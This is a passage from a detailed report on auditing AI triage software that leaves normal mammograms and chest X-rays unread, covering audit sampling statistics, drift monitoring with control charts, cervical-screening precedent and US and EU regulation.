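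Breast screening audits need far larger samples because misses are rarer. To show that fewer than one cleared mammogram in 1,800 contains a detectable cancer, the rate in Córdoba, radiologists would have to read 5,400 cleared mammograms and find no cancer in any of them. At the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds per mammogram, this would take one radiologist about 61 hours.

These calculations assume that the audit reader finds every miss, but she will miss some herself. If her catch rate is 60%, a true miss rate of 0.25% will look like 0.15%. A programme can correct for this by dividing the observed rate by the catch rate. The upper bound after a clean sample becomes 3/(*n* × catch rate), so at a 60% catch rate the hospital needs 2,000 clean readings instead of 1,200.

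The programme could estimate how often readers catch the software's misses by adding to the worklist some old examinations that the software cleared and later follow-up showed to be misses. Readers would have to believe that these cases were current, and staff would have to avoid mistakenly sending new letters to the former patients.

### A year's audit of chest X-rays

In the silent trial at the NHS hospitals, the software cleared 12,422 X-rays in 12 months. Of these, 31 (0.25%) were clinically significant misses. A yearly audit of a 10% sample would have included 1,242 X-rays and, on average, 3.1 of the misses.

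If radiologists found three misses, the estimated miss rate would be 0.24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.71%, or about one in 2,000 to one in 140. This may be precise enough to rule out a disastrous miss rate, but not to tell a good product from a mediocre one.

The hospitals might also want an alarm that sounds if the software gets worse. Chance makes the number of misses in the sample vary, roughly according to a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

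e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

With 3.1 misses expected, the probability of finding seven or more is 4%. An alarm set at seven would therefore seldom sound without cause. But if the miss rate doubled, the expected number would be 6.2, and the probability of finding seven or more would be only 43%. The audit would more often than not fail to notice that the software had become twice as dangerous. A larger sample does better:

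| Share of cleared X-rays read | X-rays read | Misses expected | Alarm set at | False alarm | Detects a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,242 | 3.1 | 7 | 4% | 43% |
| 20% | 2,484 | 6.2 | 11 | 5% | 69% |
| 30% | 3,727 | 9.3 | 15 | 5% | 83% |

Auditing 10% of the unread examinations for two years has the same statistical effect as auditing 20% for one year, but a doubled miss rate would harm about 31 more patients in each year of the audit.

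Lowering the alarm threshold takes less work. With a 10% sample and a threshold of five, the chance of detecting a doubling rises to 74%, but the alarm would also sound in one year out of five when nothing had changed. That trade-off is sensible if an alarm only leads radiologists to read a second, larger sample, but not if every alarm shuts the software down.

A hospital auditing alone could learn very little. With a fifth of the caseload, it would read about 250 sampled X-rays a year and expect 0.6 misses. It would probably find none, and even if its miss rate had doubled, it would still have a 29% chance of finding none. Pooling the results solves that problem but can hide a fault at one site. If the miss rate tripled at one of the five hospitals and stayed the same at the others, the pooled count would reach the alarm threshold of seven misses only about 15% of the time. Hospitals therefore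 also need faster signals that do not depend on finding misses, such as a sudden change in the share of X-rays the software clears.

### Reading more of the doubtful cases

A programme can find more misses with the same number of readings by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. The obvious place is just below the threshold, among examinations that the software nearly sent to a radiologist.

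The sample then no longer resembles the cleared examinations as a whole, so the programme has to weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. If radiologists read one in four examinations from a group, each miss they find there stands for four. In this example the total matches the silent trial, but the division by score is invented:

| Score | Cleared X-rays | Misses among them | Share read | Misses found, on average | Weight | Estimated misses |
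|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,422 | 24 | 1 in 4 | 6.0 | 4 | 24 |
| Lower | 10,000 | 7 | 1 in 16 | 0.4 | 16 | 7 |
| All | 12,422 | 31 | about 1 in 10 | 6.4 | – | 31 |

Radiologists read about 1,230 X-rays, almost the same number as in the simple sample, and find twice as many misses, so twice as many patients get a corrected report. The estimate of the miss rate improves less, and is about as precise as one from a simple sample of 1,850 X-rays. This is because each miss found among the lower scores counts 16 times, so a single one changes the total a lot.

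This design is least likely to sample cases in which the software was confidently wrong. In the example, the sample contains none of the seven low-scoring misses in 64% of years, so the estimate omits them. Yet a serious fault could easily appear first in these cases, for example if the software gave very low scores to cancers on images from a new scanner. A programme that read only the examinations near the threshold would not detect that fault.

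Every cleared examination needs some chance of being selected for audit, however low its score. The programme can also oversample by features other than the score, such as a newly installed scanner or a type of image with known problems. In Córdoba, nine of the 11 known misses were in women who had tomosynthesis, so it would make sense to read a larger share of tomosynthesis examinations than of ordinary mammograms.

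### Waiting for later diagnoses

Outcome linkage matches the software's results to patients' later diagnoses. It covers every cleared examination instead of a tenth, and nobody has to read an image until a cancer appears. For breast screening, this mostly means counting interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen among women whose examinations the software cleared.

The main drawback is the delay: follow-up in PRAIM takes two to three years, and a vendor may have replaced the model by then. If the look-back then finds too many cancers, the programme learns about software it no longer uses, and the women affected have already been diagnosed.

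*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of cervical screening in Poland that looked for negative smears in women who later developed invasive cervical cancer. The programme carried out about 3.06 million screening smears from 2010 to 2013, and the investigators identified 613 potential false negatives, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative smears. They reviewed the slides between 2018 and 2021, at least five years after the women were screened.

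A later cancer does not prove that anyone made a mistake, since the abnormal cells may have been missing from the smear. Someone has to re-examine the slide, but a reader who knows that cancer followed will be inclined to find early signs of it. The Polish investigators therefore added 1,226 randomly selected slides, two for every suspected false negative, so that their three expert pathologists could not assume that any particular slide came from a woman with cancer. An investigator could do the same with cleared mammograms. The protection is incomplete, because experts who know the proportions will still expect about a third of the slides to be suspect.

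The audit also lost many of its cases. Laboratories refused to hand over some slides and could not supply others, and after further exclusions the investigators analysed 374 of the 613, or 61%. They concluded that their results applied to all 613 because the analysed slides differed significantly from the rest in only one recorded respect, whether the report mentioned an infection. That is reasonable for the recorded features, but a laboratory that suspected it had made a bad mistake would have had a motive to keep the slide, and the records would not show that.

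Linkage and sampling are also biased in different directions. Linkage includes cancers that no reader could have seen, which overstates the harm from leaving examinations unread. It also leaves out patients who moved away or died of something else before a diagnosis, and it works poorly for conditions that registries do not record. A cancer registry will show a missed lung tumour, but not a collapsed lung treated at another hospital. Sampling finds disease that a clinician can see now, some of it harmless, and overlooks whatever the audit reader also misses.

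A programme needs both methods. The sample provides an estimate within months of how many abnormalities a reader would have caught. Linkage takes longer, but it shows how many patients became ill after a normal result and provides the confirmed misses that the programme needs to test its audit readers.

### The precedent from cervical screening

Laboratories that examine cervical smears have dealt with unread and underread negatives for decades. A cytotechnologist searches each slide for abnormal cells, and most slides have none. The US cytology standard in the eCFR requires a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to review at least 10% of the cases that staff interpreted as negative. The laboratory must select the cases at random from its total caseload, include patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer, and finish the review before reporting the results.

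This is a mild form of oversampling. The standard does not cover weighting, so a laboratory that reviewed many high-risk patients and used the raw share of errors would overestimate its overall error rate.

When a patient has a high-grade lesion or a cancer, the standard also requires the laboratory to review all her negative specimens from the previous five years, if it still has them. If the laboratory finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her physician and issue an amended report.

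Software was first used in this system to audit human screening. In September 1995, the FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC, an automated slide reader made by the US company NeoPath, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* explains that laboratories could use it to recheck slides that people had already screened.

NeoPath then wanted the device to screen slides first and clear some of them. According to *In Brief*, a trade press report in The Gray Sheet, an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing the device with ordinary reading by cytologists. The company submitted new data. In a Federal Register notice, *Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (1998), the FDA announced a meeting that January on a computerised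 reader that would select smears for "no further review".

The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. Under the approval statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the device may identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and it must select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated as high risk.

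In a laboratory with 10,000 eligible slides, up to 2,500 would therefore go unread and at least 1,500 would get a second manual review. The manufacturer, BD, still sells the device's successor with the option of leaving up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides unreviewed.

This device is a closer precedent for rule-out in breast screening than the retinal software IDx-DR, because it took over slides that specialists were already reading. It was also used more cautiously. Its share was capped at 25%, whereas software in Córdoba cleared 64% of examinations, and high-risk slides were excluded, which kept a human reader for the women most likely to have disease.

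But the precedent lacks an audit of the software. According to BD, laboratories can use the current system to direct full review at the slides most likely to be abnormal. This is a good way to find human readers' errors but a poor way to find the software's own, because the software is least likely to select the slides it has wrongly ranked among the safest.

The 10% review does not clearly cover slides that the device cleared. Its wording applies to cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative, and no individual has interpreted these slides. Under the standard, laboratories that use automated devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements. The five-year look-back covers all negative specimens, so a cytotechnologist may read a cleared slide for the first time after the patient has developed cancer. Cervical screening lacks a review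 of a random sample of cleared slides, and anyone who cites it in support of rule-out should add one.

### Shared audits and what a log must record

The cytology standard is still a useful published framework for an audit. Every year, a laboratory must count the cases it examined, its reports by diagnosis, the cases in which the smear and the tissue biopsy disagreed, and the negatives that rescreening reclassified as abnormal. It must also compare each person's case reviews with the laboratory's overall figures and document the reasons for any deviation. A screening programme could apply the same rules to its software by treating it as one of the readers.

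Breast screening already audits individual readers. The Royal College of Radiologists has a template for measuring how often a reader finds or misses a cancer. This is possible because another radiologist reads the same images. When AI rules out an examination, no radiologist reads it, so radiologists have to read a sample of these examinations for the audit.

Since one hospital sees so few misses, a shared registry would be the natural place to combine results. A common way to monitor imaging software is to compare its output with the radiologist's report, as Storey and colleagues did in their silent trial. An examination that nobody reads has no such report, so hospitals would need to submit their audit readings as well as their routine data for the registry to cover the cleared cases. The Polish experience suggests that participation should be compulsory and that the registry should be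 able to obtain the original images.

The registry would also need to keep results separate by site and software version, so that a fault at one hospital does not disappear into the average. That requires a detailed log for every examination, whatever the law obliges a hospital to keep:

| What the log records | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and exact score | To see whether an update or a change of threshold explains a cluster of misses |
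| Site, scanner and type of image | To find faults that affect only some equipment |
| Whether the software could process the image | To keep a failed analysis from counting as a normal result |
| Where the case went, who opened the images and when | To distinguish a reading from a signature |
| The chance of selection for the audit | To calculate the weights |
| The audit reader's first opinion, and the adjudicators' decision and reasons | To separate software misses from false alarms and borderline findings |
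| When the patient received the result, and any correction | To confirm that someone acted on each miss |
| Later diagnoses | To link outcomes to the original result |

Some of these entries cannot be reconstructed later. If the software stores only the word "normal", nobody can tell whether a missed cancer scored just below the threshold or near zero. If a hospital changes its sampling rate mid-year without recording the change, it cannot weight the misses correctly.

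The log has to cover every cleared examination, including the nine in ten that the audit leaves out, because the hospital will have to find those cases again if the sample reveals a fault. The log should also keep each image exactly as the software received it, because a radiologist viewing a reprocessed version may see a tumour that was not visible in the original, or miss one that was.

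## Monitoring performance and returning work to clinicians

An audit takes months to produce an estimate, but software can start clearing the wrong cases the day a hospital installs a new scanner. Programmes therefore also need earlier signs of drift (a change in the software's performance after deployment) and a way to return the work to clinicians when those signs appear.

### How a fixed threshold starts clearing the wrong cases

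A score depends on both the tissue and how the scanner renders it, so a new scanner can shift every score while the threshold stays the same. If scores rise, radiologists get more normal examinations to read. If scores fall, the software clears more examinations, including some with cancer.

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (DeVries) reports a test of a commercial AI product on 55,916 past screens from NHS Grampian, the Scottish service that later hosted GEMINI. At the vendor's standard threshold, the software would have recalled 47.7% of women, so the vendor set a stricter one for the site. The software's monthly recall rate was then 8% to 13% until the service upgraded the software on its mammography machines. After the upgrade, the AI's scores rose and its recall rate jumped to between 24% and 39%, although the AI had not changed and the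 human first readers' recall rate hardly moved. The investigators traced the change to the upgrade using the version numbers stored with the images.

In a Swiss programme, the AI's scores were too low, which is the more dangerous problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine.

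| Machine | Median score | Flagged by the software | Screen-detected cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

Blum and colleagues chose this threshold for recalling women. Rule-out software would use a lower one, but the mismatch would remain. A threshold of 10 would clear about half of the Siemens examinations and more than three-quarters of the Philips ones. The vendor had licensed the product for all three machines, and the programme did not know that the scores differed.

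Other products can err in the opposite direction on the same equipment. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three products on Swedish images. With thresholds set on GE images, the products found 11% to 33% more cancers than intended on Philips images, but also raised many more false alarms. With thresholds set on Philips images, they found 13% to 33% fewer cancers than intended on GE images. A programme therefore can't apply one product's correction to another.

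Some evaluations are more reassuring. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, sensitivity in the UK varied only from 76.9% to 79.9% across machines from three manufacturers. But a good result on a manufacturer's existing machines may not hold for its next model. The same product appears to have been used in Grampian, on a newer Hologic model on which nobody had evaluated it. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar jump with Google's software, which recalled 10.9% of women on that newer model and 6.3% on its predecessor.

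The mix of patients changes as well. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds on women aged 70 to 74 and applied them to all women screened, the software found 2% to 9% fewer cancers than intended. A programme that extends screening to younger women could have the same problem. Changes in who is referred can do harm even if the software's sensitivity stays the same. If family doctors start sending sicker patients for chest X-rays and the share with disease doubles, the number of missed cases doubles too.

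Vendors also replace the model itself. A hospital can check a new version by running it on stored images with known diagnoses. That test would not have caught the Grampian problem, because stored images never pass through the upgraded machine.

### What each signal shows about misses

The fastest signals say the least about missed disease.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
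|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on images and equipment | Seconds to a day | A new machine, a new software version or poor images | Whether the change affects results |
| Distribution of scores | Days | A general shift in scores | Whether cancers shifted too |
| Share of cases cleared | Days to weeks | More or fewer cases passing the threshold | Which cleared cases have disease |
| Disagreement with readers | Weeks | Differing judgements on cases that both assess | Anything about unread cases |
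| Recall and detection rates | Weeks for recalls, months to years for detection | A jump in recalls or a large fall in cancers found | A small rise in misses |
| Later diagnoses | Years | The missed cancers themselves | Whether the current version has the same fault |

In Grampian, an alert on any change of version number would have caught the upgrade with the first image. More elaborate checks compare the images themselves. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system from Newton's Tree, using two commercial AI products and past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. At one trust the system marked 78 of 898 images as unusual, and most of these had quality problems such as poor positioning. But its cut-off would mark a little under a tenth of such images even if nothing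 had changed, so that count is not evidence of drift.

FAMOS also tracked how often each product reported each finding, allowing for patients' age and sex. It raised four alerts, two for findings that had become more common and two for findings that had become rarer. Each combination of finding, product and direction of change had its own chart, and each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the four alerts may therefore be due to chance.

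A steady share of flagged cases is weak evidence that software still works. DeepHealth, which sells mammography software, reported that the share of cases its model flagged as suspicious stayed stable for a year and concluded that there was no significant drift. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, if the software's misses doubled from 3.5 to 7 and nothing else changed, the share cleared would rise by 0.035 percentage points, too small a change to notice.

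Tracking how often the AI disagrees with radiologists comes closer to measuring its accuracy. According to *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, hospitals cannot determine sensitivity in real time but can use agreement with the radiologist's report as a substitute. Cases the AI clears have no such report, so *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a sample of them.

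Agreement can also rise because clinicians stop checking the AI's output. At one of the FAMOS trusts, readers accepted the output more often with each session, from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth, according to the fitted model. They may have stopped checking, or they may have learned when to trust the AI. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no confirmed diagnoses.

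Recall rates respond within weeks but are hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After they adjusted the threshold, the software's rate was at that limit at one London service but still 10% at the other, compared with 4.7% for that service's first readers. Both rates varied a lot from week to week, which makes drift hard to see.

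Faults take even longer to show up in detection rates. If misses doubled, a programme would need about 220,000 examinations before the fall in cancers sent for reading was twice the usual chance variation. A site that screens 150 women a day would take almost six years to reach that number. Vara says its platform handles over 250,000 screenings a month, so pooled data could reveal a fault common to all sites in about a month, but not a fault at a single site.

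### A control chart for the share of cases cleared

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations that would look unremarkable on any single day. Manufacturers used it first, to monitor production.

Suppose a site screens 150 women a day and its software normally clears 60%. Chance alone gives the daily share a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The site wants to detect a lasting change of that size. It sets an allowance of half the change, 2 points, and an alarm limit of five standard deviations, 20 points. If *x* is today's share in per cent, it updates two totals each evening:

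upper total = max(0, yesterday's upper total + *x* − 60 − 2)

lower total = max(0, yesterday's lower total + 60 − *x* − 2)

The alarm sounds when either total exceeds 20. If the software clears 63%, 58%, 66%, 65%, 62%, 67%, 69% and 64% on eight successive days, the upper total runs 1, 0, 4, 7, 7, 12, 19, 21, and the alarm sounds on the eighth day. A simpler rule that triggers only when a single day reaches 72%, three standard deviations above normal, would not have raised an alarm.

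If the true share rises to 64%, the upper total grows by about 2 points a day and takes about 10 days to reach the limit. Smaller changes take much longer to detect:

| New share cleared | Average delay, working days | Extra examinations cleared before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 139 | about 210 |
| 62% | 38 | about 110 |
| 64% | 10 | about 60 |
| 68% | 4 | about 50 |

With no change at all, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 465 working days, or nearly two years.

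The daily share varies more in real services, perhaps because some clinics see more first-time attenders. If it varies by 6 points instead of 4, the same chart gives a false alarm about every seven weeks. Widening the allowance and the limit in proportion fixes this, but the average delay in detecting a rise to 64% doubles to about 21 days.

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested such a chart on real mammograms. Partway through a simulated run of 100 examinations a day, they applied a filter that removed noise from the images. The AI's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, and with a limit of five standard deviations the chart detected this in about four days on average. They knew that none of the women had cancer, which staff in a live service would not know. The drift looked like an improvement,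 since the AI called more healthy women normal. It might have called more women with cancer normal too, but the dataset had too few cancers to chart sensitivity.

A control chart needs an initial period in which the software is known to work well. If a site's threshold is wrong from the start, as it would have been for the Swiss Philips machines, the fault will become part of the chart's baseline.

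### What Vara has shown about ATMON

Vara's rule-out certificate depends largely on a system called Autonomous-Triage Monitoring (ATMON). According to Vara's press release, ATMON sets each site's operating point and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. If the signals go outside defined limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading. The company says it also monitors cancer detection and recall rates, and has tracked every clinical case since its first in Germany in 2019.

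This design is sensible because a separate operating point for each site addresses the problem in Grampian, and hardware tracking would catch a change of machine at once. But Vara's announcements do not give the limits, the expected delay or the false alarm rate, and they cite no test of the monitor. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* and MedTech Dive repeat the description and attribute it to the company.

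PRAIM tested the model with radiologists reading every examination, and *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated automatic triage on test sets drawn from about 1.2 million German mammography studies. Neither published study shows whether ATMON would detect a failing site in time.

Vara could answer much of this from its own records. Its seven years of data must include many scanner replacements and upgrades. The company could replay those periods through ATMON and publish how many changes ATMON detected, how many days each detection took and how often it raised false alarms. An outside group could also add artificial faults without telling Vara in advance.

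Some radiologists doubt that any monitor is good enough. At a debate in December 2025, nine months before Vara's announcement, the chest radiologist Warren Gefter said that autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous, real-time drift detection, and that such methods "frankly, do not exist currently". Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter argued against fully autonomous interpretation but accepted that AI does well at narrower tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays. His opponent, Saurabh Jha, compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces without a pathologist checking each one.

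Gefter is right if drift means a loss of sensitivity. Monitors can detect a changed image or a shifted score within days, but no fast signal shows how many cancers the software is clearing. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* adds that detection depends heavily on sample size, which puts small sites at a disadvantage. Jha's comparison also leaves out that laboratories check their analysers by running control materials with known values through the same machines as patients' blood. A mammography site cannot do the same, because it would have to scan a woman with a known hidden cancer every day.

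### Who stops the software and when it may restart

Vara says that ATMON reverts a site to full reading, but also that it alerts radiologists when they should take back control. These are different arrangements, and a programme should establish in advance which one it has.

Stopping pre-screening automatically would add little work for radiologists. At the example site, they would read 90 more examinations a day. With two readers per examination and 41 seconds per reading, this would take about two hours in total. A false alarm that took a week to investigate would add about 10 hours of reading, roughly once every two years. Waiting for a committee to meet before stopping would save little of that time and could leave examinations that show cancer unread.

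A person needs to decide whether to restart the software, preferably the screening service's clinical lead and not the vendor, which has a commercial interest in keeping it running. In some cases, the service should stop the software without waiting for an alarm. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, recommends agreeing on triggers beforehand, including worse results after a scanner, staining or model update. A mammography service could go further and return to full reading after every machine upgrade until it has checked the threshold.

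That check can take weeks. After the Grampian upgrade, the vendor needed 35 additional cancers to set a stable threshold. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the example site would have to screen about 5,000 women to find that many, which would take nearly seven weeks. A new threshold also doesn't always solve the problem. In the Swiss study, the software still failed to flag 8 of the 33 screen-detected cancers with a separate threshold for the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes may have to withdraw AI from some devices.

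### Rereading the cases already cleared

By the time an alarm sounds, the software has already cleared cases under the faulty conditions. The control chart gives a rough starting date, because the change probably began soon after the total last stood at zero. In the eight-day example, that was the second day. If the equipment log shows an upgrade, the service can use the upgrade date instead and reread only the images from the affected machine.

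If the share of examinations the software clears rose from 60% to 64%, it would clear about 1,000 in the 10 days before the alarm, and one radiologist could reread them in about 11 hours. If the share rose only to 61%, the software would clear nearly 13,000 before the alarm, and rereading them would take about 145 hours. The service should reread every cleared examination because it can't tell which ones were cleared as a result of the rise (60 in the first case, 210 in the second). Even the lowest scores may be wrong if the scanner has changed.

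Most of these women will already have a letter saying that their screen was normal. If a service held such letters for two weeks, it would usually find a sudden fault before sending them, but every healthy woman would wait longer for her result.

Rereading also depends on keeping the records. In the FAMOS study, the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the investigators lost the image and output data from one of the two trusts because they extracted them too late. The 139-day delay in the table, which excludes weekends, is more than four times as long as that retention period. The study did not test any corrective action.

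### Whether enough readers remain

Programmes adopt rule-out because they are short of radiologists, but they need radiologists to take the reading back. Nash and colleagues put the UK shortfall at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028. A department that had used the time saved to cut posts or take on other work might have nobody available to do the reading.

If software clears a share *c* of examinations and each of the rest gets the same number of readings as before, a return to full reading multiplies the workload by

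1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

If the work had been returned to readers in Córdoba, where the software cleared 63.6% of cases, they would have had to do 2.75 times their usual work. A fault in the model could return work to readers at every site at once. If all 250,000 monthly screenings on Vara's platform used rule-out and 60% went unread, double reading the unread cases would take about 3,400 hours a month. Neighbouring services could not help one another because all would be short of readers.

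The readers also need to stay in practice because they may lose skill. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping some normal X-rays in radiologists' lists, partly so that they stay confident about calling an image normal. A planned week of full reading every few months would serve the same purpose and show whether the department could cope with the workload.

The formula also gives a limit on how much a programme should let its software clear. If its readers could manage 50% more work for the seven weeks it might take to set a new threshold, the software should clear no more than a third of examinations. The 25% cap on the cervical slide reader is within this limit, since full review would add only a third to the work, but the share cleared in Córdoba is above it.

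## What law and regulators require

Few legal rules deal with pre-screening directly. Device law determines whether a company may sell the software, and AI and data protection law add duties for the company and the hospital. Radiation and mammography rules that predate this software determine who has to evaluate an image, and they do more than the newer laws to keep a clinician in the process.

### When US decision-support software escapes device regulation

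In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but its four conditions come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a monitoring system.
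2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Pre-screening software fails the first condition because it analyses an image, and a good explanation of the result does not change that. The FDA counts X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, pathology slides and photographs of skin as medical images.

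FDA treats a statement in a radiologist's written report, such as "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present", as medical information. A program that works from the report may therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that works from the mammogram cannot be.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device and usually needs FDA's authorisation before sale. FDA can authorise an opaque product if the manufacturer's evidence on safety and performance is good enough. The fourth condition therefore gives a company a reason to explain its product's recommendations only if the product does not analyse images.

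### What "independently review the basis" means

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the developer built and tested it. The description should be in plain language, even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. It should cover the logic or methods, the data, and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. The output should also provide information about the individual patient, including which data were missing or corrupted.

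One of FDA's examples shows how much this demands. A program analyses a patient's medical record, including the findings of her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and describes its purpose and performance. FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons:

- The clinician cannot tell which information from the record the program considered.
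- She has no details about the development and validation data, such as breast density or the distribution of cases across sites.
- She does not know which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The first two reasons concern evidence a hospital could check once, before buying the product, and only the third concerns an explanation of the individual result. The FDA does not ask for proof that the explanation is faithful, though it says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information.

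### Where the warning about automation bias went

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and law firms disagree about what happened to its discussion of automation bias, which was part of the third condition in the 2022 version. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA removed the discussion, which widened the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that FDA moved it to the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the same move for the related limit on time-critical decisions.

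The text supports Cooley and Covington. Under the fourth condition, FDA defines automation bias and warns that it increases when a clinician has to act urgently. The agency also says it considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Software has to meet all four conditions, so moving these factors from one condition to another does not exempt a product that fails on them.

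Some of the confusion came from FDA's drafting. The National Law Review reported that the 6 January version still applied the time-critical limit to the third condition in at least one place. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January and deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, listing the change as a minor correction.

The revision relaxed FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options. The revised passage under the fourth condition omits this warning. FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Image-analysis software does not benefit from these changes because it still fails the first condition.

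Cooley objects that FDA's guidance cites only one paper, from 2004, to support the agency's concern about automation bias. The criticism is fair, but there is much better evidence for the concern, including the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues.

### Cleared triage devices presuppose a reader

Under FDA's definition, triage and notification software leaves every case in the queue for someone to read. The manufacturer has to show that the device triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews urgent images. The manufacturer does not have to show that unflagged images are safe to leave unread.

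A company would need a new authorisation, with evidence for that use, to sell the same software for rule-out. US law allows such an authorisation in principle, as FDA showed when it authorised the retinal software IDx-DR. A hospital that stopped reading unflagged scans would be using a triage device outside its authorised purpose. FDA regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to others, so the main restraints on the hospital would be other regulations, insurers' payment rules and the risk of a lawsuit.

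The rules are stricter for mammography. Federal regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require every examination to have a written report naming the physician who interpreted it, and that physician must have specified training and experience. Even if FDA authorised a product for rule-out, a US clinic could not report a mammogram on the software's result alone unless the agency also changed those regulations.

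### The US disclosure rule ends in December 2026

In a separate federal rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record systems, required developers to tell clinicians how predictive tools were built. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had until the end of 2024 to provide "source attributes" for decision-support tools, including the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version from within the system. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

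The rule applied to developers of certified health record systems for the tools they supplied with those systems. It did not directly apply to a company that sold mammography software to a radiology department, so it never covered most pre-screening products.

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the existing decision-support rules, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but still dropped this requirement. The rule removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward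 Course* (2026). Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC dropped the requirement because developers reported that most clinical users engaged little with the information. That is plausible, since a clinician seeing a patient has little time to read about training data. But it is a weak reason to drop the requirement altogether, because the hospital staff who choose and test a tool also need this information. From late December, they will have to negotiate for it in their contracts, although device rules and anti-discrimination law may still require some disclosure.

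### EU device certification and the AI Act

The EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, places diagnostic software in a risk class according to the harm a wrong decision could cause. Class IIb, which includes ChestLink and Vara's rule-out product, covers software that informs decisions that could lead to a serious deterioration in a person's health. A notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence before such a product goes on sale, and the manufacturer must keep collecting performance data afterwards. The regulation does not require a clinician to read every image, nor does it require the software to explain each result.

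The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include any medical device that contains AI and needs assessment by a notified body. Four of its articles affect pre-screening most:

| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Manufacturer | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| 13 | Manufacturer | Make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output, and state its accuracy and known limits |
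| 14 | Manufacturer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Hospital or screening programme | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with authority, monitor the system and keep its logs |

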